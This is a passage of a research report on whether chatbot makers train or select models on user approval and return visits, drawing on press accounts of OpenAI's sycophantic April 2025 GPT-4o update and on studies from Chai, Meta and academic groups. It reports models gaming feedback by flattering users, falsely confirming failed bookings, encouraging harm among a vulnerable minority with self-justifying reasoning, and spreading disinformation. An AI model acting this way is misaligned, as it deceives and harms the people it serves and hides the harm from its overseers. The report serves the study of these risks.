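However, selecting one model out of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits of information ($\log_2 10$) about what users respond to, while reinforcement learning can draw on millions of scores. Selection is therefore unlikely to produce an elaborate trick for keeping people talking unless one of the candidates already has it.

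Repeating the process partly offsets this weakness. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If a company chose the candidate with the highest return rate out of ten at each of five updates, and each new set of candidates varied just as widely around the previous winner, the return rate would rise by nearly 4 percentage points. Real gains would shrink as the easy improvements ran out. OpenAI hasn't published how many candidates it tests or how much the candidates' return rates vary.

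### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Users quickly complained about flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

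OpenAI says that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If the rewards are added in a weighted sum, a new reward can weaken the influence of an old one even when the old one's weight stays the same, because the old reward then determines the outcome of fewer close calls between two answers.

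According to the same account, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because of the "positive signals" from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It didn't specify those signals, but its A/B tests cover usage patterns as well as ratings, so the signals may have included return visits.

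Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's engineers created many versions of the update, then tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as "HH", and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though its Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

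The detail about daily returns comes from a press report that relies on employees' accounts, but the rest of the report closely matches what OpenAI published. Together, the two sources are strong evidence that OpenAI chose a model partly by how users responded, and fairly good evidence that return visits were part of the comparison. They don't show that return visits decided the choice, because HH also won on users' stated preferences, and a company that ignored returns might have chosen it too. The effect of selection would also have been weaker than in the example above if there were only a handful of candidates, since the best of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean.

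The episode also doesn't show that OpenAI rewarded the model for bringing people back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that investigated HH concluded its training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked, which is a measure of approval rather than of return visits. Some later retellings went further. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the investigation as finding that OpenAI had "optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates". Hill and Valentino-DeVries did write that the company turned a dial that made usage go up, but they describe OpenAI rewarding the model for approval and then choosing among finished versions.

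The version that OpenAI restored, "GG", dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. Companies choose between whole models, so they may accept an unwanted habit to keep a model's other abilities. If OpenAI then used GG's answers to fine-tune later models, those models could have learned the same sycophancy. This is an inference from OpenAI's general practice, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that it happened.

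### User preferences and the rise in daily users

OpenAI was training on user approval well before it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) in the Wall Street Journal. Low (2025) reposted the article as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT was showing users two answers side by side millions of times a day and asking which they preferred, and OpenAI used these choices to train GPT-4o. People who worked on the training called this method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

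Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained heavily on such signals improved little on its internal tests of science and reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one. ChatGPT's daily users also increased. A person who worked on the model described this increase to Schechner and colleagues as "like a 'wow' bump" rather than a small, statistically significant one.

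According to the sources in this press report, training on approval increased the number of daily users, though that number was not part of the reward. The size of the effect is uncertain. Schechner and colleagues cite internal dashboards of daily active users, which can also rise because of publicity, new features or newcomers who have never tried the old version. They don't describe an A/B test that would isolate the effect of the training.

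Engagement may still have influenced the reward indirectly. GPT-4o's success with users led OpenAI's engineers to keep relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Managers closely followed GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers and praised it at staff meetings. If OpenAI judged the model's success partly by those numbers, it kept an approval reward partly because the reward raised engagement. That inference seems reasonable, but it is unclear from the article how much the user numbers mattered compared with the votes on LM Arena.

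In a memo of December 2025, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". As an example, he said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena, which suggests that he had users' preferences in mind. The phrase could also include return visits, but the passages the Journal quoted don't mention them. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company carefully balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. OpenAI also told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that feedback signals would not become too powerful. In both replies, OpenAI accepted that user feedback is part of training and addressed only how much weight it gets.

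### Reports about engagement metrics at OpenAI and xAI

Another report comes closer to describing an engagement reward. In late 2025, The Information, a technology publication, ran *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era*, about the influence of former Meta employees at OpenAI. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* summarises the article and adds that there were signs that growth targets were influencing OpenAI's research team. Engagement metrics reportedly took precedence during post-training. The aim was to get weekly users to log in daily, and some employees objected.

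"Taking precedence" could mean that OpenAI put predicted return visits into the reward. It could also mean that researchers trained several models in the usual way and kept the one with the best engagement figures, or that managers judged the post-training team by user growth and left the methods to the team. Only in the first case would the model be rewarded for engagement. The claim is also second-hand and hedged, so it is much weaker evidence than the account of HH, which gives a version, a date and the number of sources.

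ChatGPT often follows an answer with several suggestions for what to do next, which The Decoder calls a standard engagement tactic. This behavior is consistent with an engagement reward, but it could also have arisen because users voted for answers with suggestions, graders thought the suggestions were helpful, or the system prompt included an instruction to offer them.

There is firmer evidence that OpenAI wanted growth. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of the product, and that the decision was controversial among staff. In October 2025, Turley announced a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. He also wrote that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with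 users. ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

These facts establish a motive, but they are weak evidence about training, because a company can also seek users through advertising, lower prices, new features and more accurate answers. They also apply to a particular period. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reports that Fidji Simo, the former head of Facebook who led OpenAI's consumer products and was central to The Information's article, had left by August 2026.

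OpenAI has also made changes that one would not expect from a company maximising engagement at any cost. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, a new default model that it had deliberately made less agreeable than GPT-4o for the sake of safety. Many users disliked it. After complaints, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to Schechner and colleagues, and the company later let customers choose a friendlier personality.

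The evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, concerns a metric and some instructions. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the company's chatbot, Grok, in meeting after meeting. Two people familiar with the meetings described the metric to the reporters. The article does not report either of them saying that xAI used it as a reward or to choose between models.

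The Post also obtained the instructions for Grok's companion characters. Ani, an anime-style companion, was instructed to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Another instruction was to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled. The intention to hold users' attention is explicit, and Siddiqui and colleagues verified the source code. But these are system prompts, which could make a model clingy even if its training had involved no engagement data. Someone who talked only to Ani would have trouble telling whether the clinginess came from the prompt or from training.

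The same investigation reports that xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing training data, to avoid teaching the chatbot to produce it, but had dropped that rule by summer 2025. Some employees suspected that the company would now produce whatever might attract and keep users. Even if they were right, people were labelling the material, and the reporters give no sign that the labels came from users' behaviour. A company can train a model to be engaging based on its managers' theory of what users want, without using any engagement data. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

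### What the companies say they optimise for

In its main public answer, in August 2025, OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success but accepted return visits. It said it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign that the product had worked. This is at most a denial about session length and clicks, and it concerns how OpenAI measures success, which may differ from what it rewards in training.

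OpenAI's spokeswoman Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries the same thing about return visits, and they report that the company calls its aim "healthy engagement". In a December 2025 post quoted in Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025), Turley said OpenAI's priorities included continued growth and making ChatGPT more capable and "even more intuitive and personal". None of these remarks mentions the reward used in training.

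After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was changing how it collected and used feedback in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. It could survey users a month later, ask them to rate old answers again, or count how many came back. In August, it said it was still improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

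Return visits would be an obvious candidate for a long-term measure, since OpenAI already records them. The company's remedy for too much approval could therefore have been to give retention more weight. This inference is speculative. OpenAI may have chosen surveys instead, or found no long-term measure reliable enough to train on.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI says that it trains its models to follow its *Model Spec* (2025), but that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the document a target to train toward and evaluate against. A rule about behaviour doesn't reveal which other signals are in the reward. A company could forbid its assistant to seek engagement and still reward return visits, trusting the rule to prevent abuse.

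The April update shows that this can fail. In February 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had expanded the Model Spec and said that future models should be more of a firm sounding board than "a sponge that doles out praise". Two months later, OpenAI released HH. The rule against sycophancy was in force, and OpenAI based its rewards partly on compliance with the Model Spec, but the other signals outweighed it.

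Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not be sycophantic or try to foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. The company uses the document in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the description of a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview with the document's main author (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

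Anthropic also says that it aims for all its other guidance and training to be consistent with the constitution. This goes further than OpenAI's statements because it covers the training as well as the result. A reward for longer conversations would be hard to reconcile with the constitution. A reward for return visits is a less clear case, because a company that believed people came back because Claude had helped them could argue that the reward fit the image of the trusted friend. Anthropic's statement is also an aim, and the company says that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the constitution.

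The table sets these statements against the five routes, on the assumption that each is sincere.

| Statement | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Time spent and clicks as measures of success | Return visits as a reward, as a prediction target or as grounds for choosing a model; approval; inheritance |
| OpenAI's replies to the Wall Street Journal, December 2025 | Excessive weight on user feedback | All five routes, with approval acknowledged |
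| OpenAI, *Model Spec* | How the model should behave | All five routes |
| Anthropic, constitution | Rewards, measured or predicted, for engagement that isn't in the user's interest | Return visits as a sign of real value; approval; choosing among finished models; inheritance |

A denial that covered every route would have to be much more specific. The company would have to say that it didn't use any record of what users did after an answer in the reward or in the data used to train a reward model, that it didn't choose or weight its approval signals by their effect on usage, and that it didn't pick the released version by return rate. It would also need to know how every model whose answers it trained on had itself been trained. Few companies would volunteer this much, and one that used return visits only as a final check on quality would have to disclose a practice that sounds worse than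 it is.

### Is retention a direct reward in any leading assistant?

None of these statements and reports shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has used retention, measured or predicted, as a reward for a general assistant. The claim about post-training at OpenAI comes closest, but it would also be true if OpenAI had only compared finished models. None of the sources describes how Google trains Gemini.

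The absence of proof is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Companies keep their reward weights secret, and the public learned about HH and LUPO only because employees talked to reporters. The method is also feasible. Slingshot AI has published a reward that includes predictions of whether users will come back, and Chai, Meta and Cursor have published studies of training on users' reactions. Those studies concern companion chatbots, AI characters and a coding tool, which have narrower purposes than ChatGPT or Claude.

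For a leading general assistant, the strongest evidence is of training on approval, which OpenAI acknowledges. The next strongest is of choosing a model partly by how often users return, which four employees described to the New York Times. A company that can raise retention in these ways has less need to train on a retention reward, which involves long delays and noisy data. These two practices are also enough to produce an assistant that flatters users and prolongs conversations, as HH did.

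## What models learned when they were trained on users' reactions

Chai and Meta have tuned chatbots to the reactions of real users and carefully measured how much those users talked, returned or approved. Academic researchers seldom have a product with millions of users, so they have used language models to simulate them, and they have looked much harder for harm. None of the studies below measures both engagement and harm well. Most of the evidence about serious harm therefore comes from small models talking to simulated users.

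### Picking the reply that keeps people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large experiment on the app of Chai Research, where people talk to bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The bot ran on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that Chai had fine-tuned on novels, and the experiment did not change its weights. Instead, each time a user wrote, the bot drafted four replies, and a much smaller reward model picked the one to show.

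The reward model learned from Chai's logs. One version predicted whether the user would keep writing after a reply. Another predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing "retry", the button for getting a different one.

This is best-of-N selection, which can only choose among the replies the bot drafts. If the bot drafts a certain kind of reply 1% of the time, at least one of four drafts will be of that kind about 4% of the time, and at least one of sixteen about 15%. Users can't see such replies more often than that, however highly the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because it changes how often the model drafts them.

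Even so, the best configuration made conversations 70% longer than without a reward model. Chai also ran a thirty-day test in which new users got one of three reward models or none. The table shows the change compared with using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
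| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting for longer conversations did lengthen them, but avoiding replies that users rejected increased retention about twice as much while hardly lengthening conversations. The retention figures each have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real but not certain. This result fits the view that return visits reflect quality better than session length does, at least on an entertainment app over one month.

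Star ratings were less useful. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings (the maximum) lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. About 84% of all ratings were four stars, so the label did little to separate good replies from ordinary ones. Engagement measures also reflect things other than the text, such as speed. When Chai added a one-second delay to every reply, conversations became 3% shorter.

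Irvine and colleagues report what users did, but not how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) examined that difference in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They used 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, gave between August 2022 and January 2023 to train classifiers that predicted whether the user would, for example, reply at all, reply at length, or reply joyfully. For each test conversation, BlenderBot then drafted twenty replies, and a classifier picked one.

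The logs came from real users, but the researchers didn't test the new replies on them. Instead, paid raters compared each new reply with BlenderBot's usual one, and GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for various traits. Its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

| How the reply was picked | Raters' net preference over the original | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
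|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most probable draft | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| User will reply | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User will write 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User will reply joyfully, in 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Picking the reply most likely to get an answer produced the largest share of controversial replies, and raters liked the chosen replies no better than the originals. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot was provoking people into writing one more time. Picking the reply most likely to get a joyful answer halved the share of controversial replies. The choice of signal therefore determined whether controversial replies became more or less common, even though all the signals came from the same logs.

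The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per row. With so few replies, chance could just about explain the rise from 17% to 24.5%, but it is a less likely explanation for the fall to 8.5%.

The second row is a useful control because it uses only the model's own probabilities and no user data. The share of replies that ask for information still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 15 points when drafts were picked for "user will reply". Most of the extra questions could therefore have come from choosing among twenty drafts by almost any sensible rule, and only the rest from what users did.

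### Training on hearts

Both of those systems selected among replies at answer time, but in 2025 Meta published an experiment in which it trained the model behind its general assistant, Meta AI, on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* counts a heart emoji as approval. The team fitted a reward model to a million logged answers to predict which ones would get a heart, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three versions were trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models fitted to annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

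Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts. Hearts became 9.7% more common with the moderate version and 28% more common with the aggressive one. Since only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart, the 28% increase is a rise from about 1.00 to 1.28 hearts per thousand answers. The 9.7% is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

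The side effects of training on hearts were easier to see than the hearts themselves. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one, which sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did.

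This happened because people tend to give a heart as they leave, when the conversation has gone well, and answers containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model picked up the association, and the assistant learned to act on it by winding conversations up. Most people would expect the reverse from a model trained to please its users.

Meta argued for using hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after adjusting for how much each person had used the assistant. But 10 points is a huge difference when the average rate is 0.1%, and the aggressive version raised the rate by only 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to return, which a correlation can't establish, a rise that small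 would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02%. The team didn't report retention for the three versions. The experiment is good evidence that training can raise approval, but almost no evidence that it raised retention.

The team tested whether its reward model could predict the behaviour of users it hadn't seen. Across ten earlier models, none of them trained on hearts, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during A/B tests. The team warns that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. The heart predictor was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so that part of the reward would not have prevented cheerful but false answers.

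### Fifteen versions of Meta's social characters

A second team at Meta looked at several of the same signals and decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues, who built the company's AI characters, used a main reward based on annotators' judgements of how engaging each reply was. They used the models that predict users' behaviour only to help choose training examples. The chatbot drafted several replies to a logged prompt, and the best-scoring one went into the next round of supervised fine-tuning. For this purpose, they kept only the predictions of continued conversation and thumbs-up clicks.

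Their reasons show what can go wrong with such data. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the predictor learned to favour a wordy answer over a question that might have been more useful. Thumbs-up clicks clustered at the end of conversations, among the thanks and flattery, as hearts had. Some topics, such as romantic role-play, drew a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so the predictor could score well from the topic alone, whatever the reply said. It also relied on how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

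Overall, the programme raised engagement among real users. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch beat their predecessors in week-long tests, and the largest gain in depth of engagement was 19.4%. Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. Letting users ask for pictures raised the breadth measure by 1.7%, and letting the characters send them unprompted contributed to a further 2.1% rise.

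The characters' style changed considerably between the first version and the fifteenth. Replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy ones fell from about 25% to under 18%. Needless refusals on real users' prompts fell from over 20% to under 5%. Emoji became more than three times as common, even after the team deliberately reduced them from a higher peak around the eleventh and twelfth versions. Reply length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens (the word-like pieces in which models write), so looking for steadily longer answers would not have revealed the engagement training.

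The seventh version did worse at maths and programming than the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. It scored 50.5% on a standard set of hard maths problems, compared with Llama's 68.0%, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%. Because this version predates the public launch, it was trained on little data from real users. The loss is probably due more to specialising the model for chat than to engagement data.

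A habit can grow during training even if nothing in the reward favours it, so the habit alone doesn't show what a model was rewarded for. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model saw, so that it couldn't favour emoji even by accident. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the conversations used as prompts, which already contained emoji that the chatbot copied and then amplified.

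The team also tracked the characters' phrases, list formatting, emoji and reply length throughout training, and wrote software to strip repetitive phrases such as "OMG" from the training data. An outsider examining the finished characters would see the traces of training that remained after engineers had removed the most obvious ones.

### Simulated users, and a vulnerable minority

A company has little reason to publish a study that looks for serious harm to its own customers, and researchers would struggle to justify deliberately exposing people to such harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues therefore used only simulated users in their experiments for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

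The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and tested it in four kinds of conversation, each one or two turns long. In the first, a user in a therapy-like chat wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In the second, a user wanted a booking that kept failing for reasons only the assistant could see. In the third, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The fourth involved a political question. Another language model played the user and reacted to the assistant's answers.

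The researchers trained the assistant with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only individual answers labelled good or bad, as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down click would label them. KTO makes the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely, relative to a reference model. The researchers then collected new conversations with the updated assistant and repeated the process.

Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was encouraging drug use and theft, telling users that failed bookings had gone through, and agreeing with extreme political views. The simulated users were designed to reward all of this. The experiment tested whether training would make a model give these harmful answers if it almost never gave them at the start. Ordinary random variation in the model's answers was enough for that to happen.

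The more important experiment no longer assumed that every user rewards harm. In the therapy chats, the researchers made as few as 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they would give a thumbs-up to encouragement of their harmful plans. Each user had a short background, which implied that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. After training, the assistant encouraged harm among the 2% and gave sensible advice to the rest. It didn't need to be told who was gullible, since it also targeted gameable users when the backgrounds distinguished them by other cues.

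The formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the reference model helps to explain how so small a group can matter, although KTO only resembles it. The formula treats each prompt separately, and the prompt includes whatever the assistant knows about the user. In an invented example, the reference model encourages a harmful plan 0.1% of the time, and a vulnerable user gives a thumbs-up to encouragement 90% of the time and to sound advice 30% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of encouragement by

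$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.9-0.3}{0.1}\right)\approx 403,$$

which raises its share from 0.1% to about 29%. For a user with the opposite tastes, the odds shrink by a similar factor. The share of vulnerable users in the population appears nowhere in the calculation. In real training it does matter, because a rare group supplies few examples and the model has to learn to recognise it, but 2% was enough here.

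The same arithmetic shows why a company might not notice. If vulnerable users are 2% of the total and the assistant always encourages them, the overall share of answers with a thumbs-up rises by only 1.2 percentage points, and the company wants that share to rise.

Published tests mostly missed the change too. Williams and colleagues ran two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained as if every user were gameable. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The benchmarks contain few conversations like those in which the model had learned to misbehave.

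The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into each round of training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy chats but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

Filtering worked better. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, but none of the versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This happened because the filter caught lies more reliably than discouragement.

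When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Someone who read only that reasoning might conclude that the model meant well, although its behaviour came from training on thumbs-up clicks.

The pattern also appeared in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, up to 27 billion parameters, the largest the researchers tried. But when conversations ran up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly. The study therefore supports claims about approval of an answer or two, but provides little evidence about an assistant that learns to build up someone's dependence over weeks.

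### Winning an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to appeal to an audience rather than a single user. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini and each given a written personality, read two versions of a text and chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the version the majority preferred, and the other also trained it to predict the reasons the audience gave.

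El and Zou call the social media result an engagement gain, but under this report's definitions the signal is approval, because the audience only stated a choice. GPT-4o then checked the texts for false claims and other faults.

The headline result is that training Qwen to write social media posts brought a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation. The trained model won 57.5% of contests against the original, where 50% would be a tie. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from a very low level, 1.66%, to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to about 49 in a test set of 1,024 news stories.

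For Llama on the same task, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after training, although the trained model won more contests. In the other nine combinations of model and fault, the faults became more common.

Another of those nine raises doubt about the cause. Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more persuasive under the first method, winning 50.08% of contests, yet the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 pitches to 15. If the model learned almost nothing about what buyers like, their preferences probably don't explain the extra falsehoods. Fine-tuning a model on its own pitches might have made it less accurate whichever pitches the buyers had chosen. El and Zou compare their trained models with untrained ones. Adding a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help to separate the two explanations.

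They made one check with real people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales text to the original's 56.2% of the time. So in the case where a model had clearly learned to persuade simulated buyers, its persuasiveness carried over to people.

### Return visits and longer conversations in 2026

Two obvious next steps are to reward models for whole conversations instead of single answers, and for users' return visits instead of their approval. Research in 2026 has gone further with the first.

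*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model over several turns with a simulated user. A reward model fitted to preferences scored every reply, and the reward for the conversation was the average score. The model still learned some of the same habits as in single-turn training, including stacking several questions in one reply and asking questions with a menu of options, although averaging over the conversation might have discouraged tricks that work once and then annoy people. Both habits would look to a user like attempts to keep the conversation going, but the reward did not measure whether the user continued or came back.

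Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash is still the closest published case to a retention reward for a language model. Work on recommender systems is more advanced, but even there engineers often avoid rewarding return visits directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* starts from a reward for return visits to Pinterest, then replaces it with a proxy based on users' later actions, such as clicking, saving and downloading.

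More recent work may make such training easier. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) builds a simulated user from the logs of a Chinese-language platform, starting with 636 million events from 2.5 million people. Given someone's history and a new item, a language model predicts whether that person will like, share, save or dislike it, and what they might comment. The items are posts rather than an assistant's answers, and the model predicts only immediate reactions. But a chatbot company with enough logs could build a similar simulator for conversations, then train against imitations of its own users without waiting for real ones to react. Such a simulator would also be a better test of the harms that Williams and colleagues found, because the share of users who reward bad advice would come from data rather than the researchers'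 assumptions.

### Which effects recur

Almost every study that looked for gaming of the signal found it. Models trained on heart reactions produced farewells, those trained on predicted replies produced provocative messages, and those trained on thumbs-up clicks from simulated customers gave false confirmations. In each case the model learned to do more of something that went with the reaction in the data. That behavior depended on when and why people gave the reaction, so it is hard to guess in advance.

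The direction of several effects depends on whether the signal was approval or engagement.

| Behaviour | Trained or selected on approval | Trained or selected on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Up with hearts; unfriendly replies down when BlenderBot picked for joy | Unfriendly replies up for BlenderBot; positive tone up for Meta's characters |
| Questions | Follow-up questions halved with hearts; other questions up for BlenderBot and in the 2026 multi-turn study | Up for BlenderBot |
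| Farewells | Up with hearts | No figures |
| False or harmful content | Up in most simulations | No figures for falsehoods; controversial replies up for BlenderBot |

Meta's characters fit the right-hand column only loosely, because their main reward was annotators' opinion of what was engaging. BlenderBot's joyful replies also fit the left-hand column loosely, because a classifier inferred the joy from what users wrote. Even so, the table is evidence against the idea that training on users' reactions produces a single personality. A cheerful tone is the most consistent result, and it is more closely tied to approval than to engagement.

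Two other findings rest on one study each. Williams and colleagues showed a model learning to treat a vulnerable minority differently, and Chai compared how labels for length and labels for rejection affected thirty-day retention. Both would matter a great deal if they held generally, and both need to be replicated.

The gap in the table's last row also matters. The studies that found the worst behaviour used approval from simulated users as the reward, so they don't show what a retention reward would do. A retention reward might do more harm, because it could favour dependence, or less, because a user who discovers that the booking never existed is unlikely to come back.

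### From small models and simulated users to deployed assistants

Meta's experiment with hearts is the best guide to how training on users' reactions would affect a deployed general assistant, because it used a large model, a real product and real users. The trained model had a bubblier tone, was less helpful and said goodbye too often. The team didn't find that it manipulated people, but they weren't testing for behaviour aimed at only a few users, and their average scores would probably have missed it.

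Several differences could explain why the simulations look so much worse. Meta's reward gave hearts a weight of at most 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In the main simulated experiments, users' feedback was the whole reward, and adding safety data or a filter helped only in part. Simulated users also react much more reliably than people do. Suppose a million real answers each have a 0.1% chance of a heart, 2% of them go to vulnerable users, and harmful encouragement would double the chance of a heart from those users. Even if all 20,000 answers to vulnerable users were harmful, they would earn only 20 extra hearts. With a billion answers, there would be 20,000 extra hearts, which a reward model might well learn from. Having little data therefore partly protects a small company in a way that a large one isn't protected.

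Greater scale could make this kind of targeting more or less likely. A more capable model should be better at working out from a conversation which kind of user it is talking to, and a product with memory gives it more information. However, large companies also give their models more safety training and check them more thoroughly. Those checks can still fail, as they did with the ChatGPT update of April 2025, but that update flattered everyone and users noticed within days. Behaviour aimed at 2% of users would produce far fewer complaints, because it would affect fewer people and they would be the least inclined to complain.

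The type of product also matters. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users have little to check an answer against. Programmers using a coding tool such as Cursor, whose developer also trains on users' reactions, will often discover that they accepted bad code when it fails to run, so their approval tracks the quality of the code more closely. A general assistant handles both kinds of request, and the same reward could improve its code while making its marriage advice worse.

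## Behaviours that might reveal engagement training, and their other explanations

In the experiments so far, researchers started with a known reward and observed the behaviour that followed. An outsider has to infer from an assistant's flattery or clinginess what reward might have produced it. Such behaviour is evidence of engagement training only if it would be rarer without that training.

### What makes a behaviour a signature

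A signature is a pattern of behaviour that is more probable if a model was trained on engagement than if it was not. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

$$LR=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{engagement training})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{no engagement training})}$$

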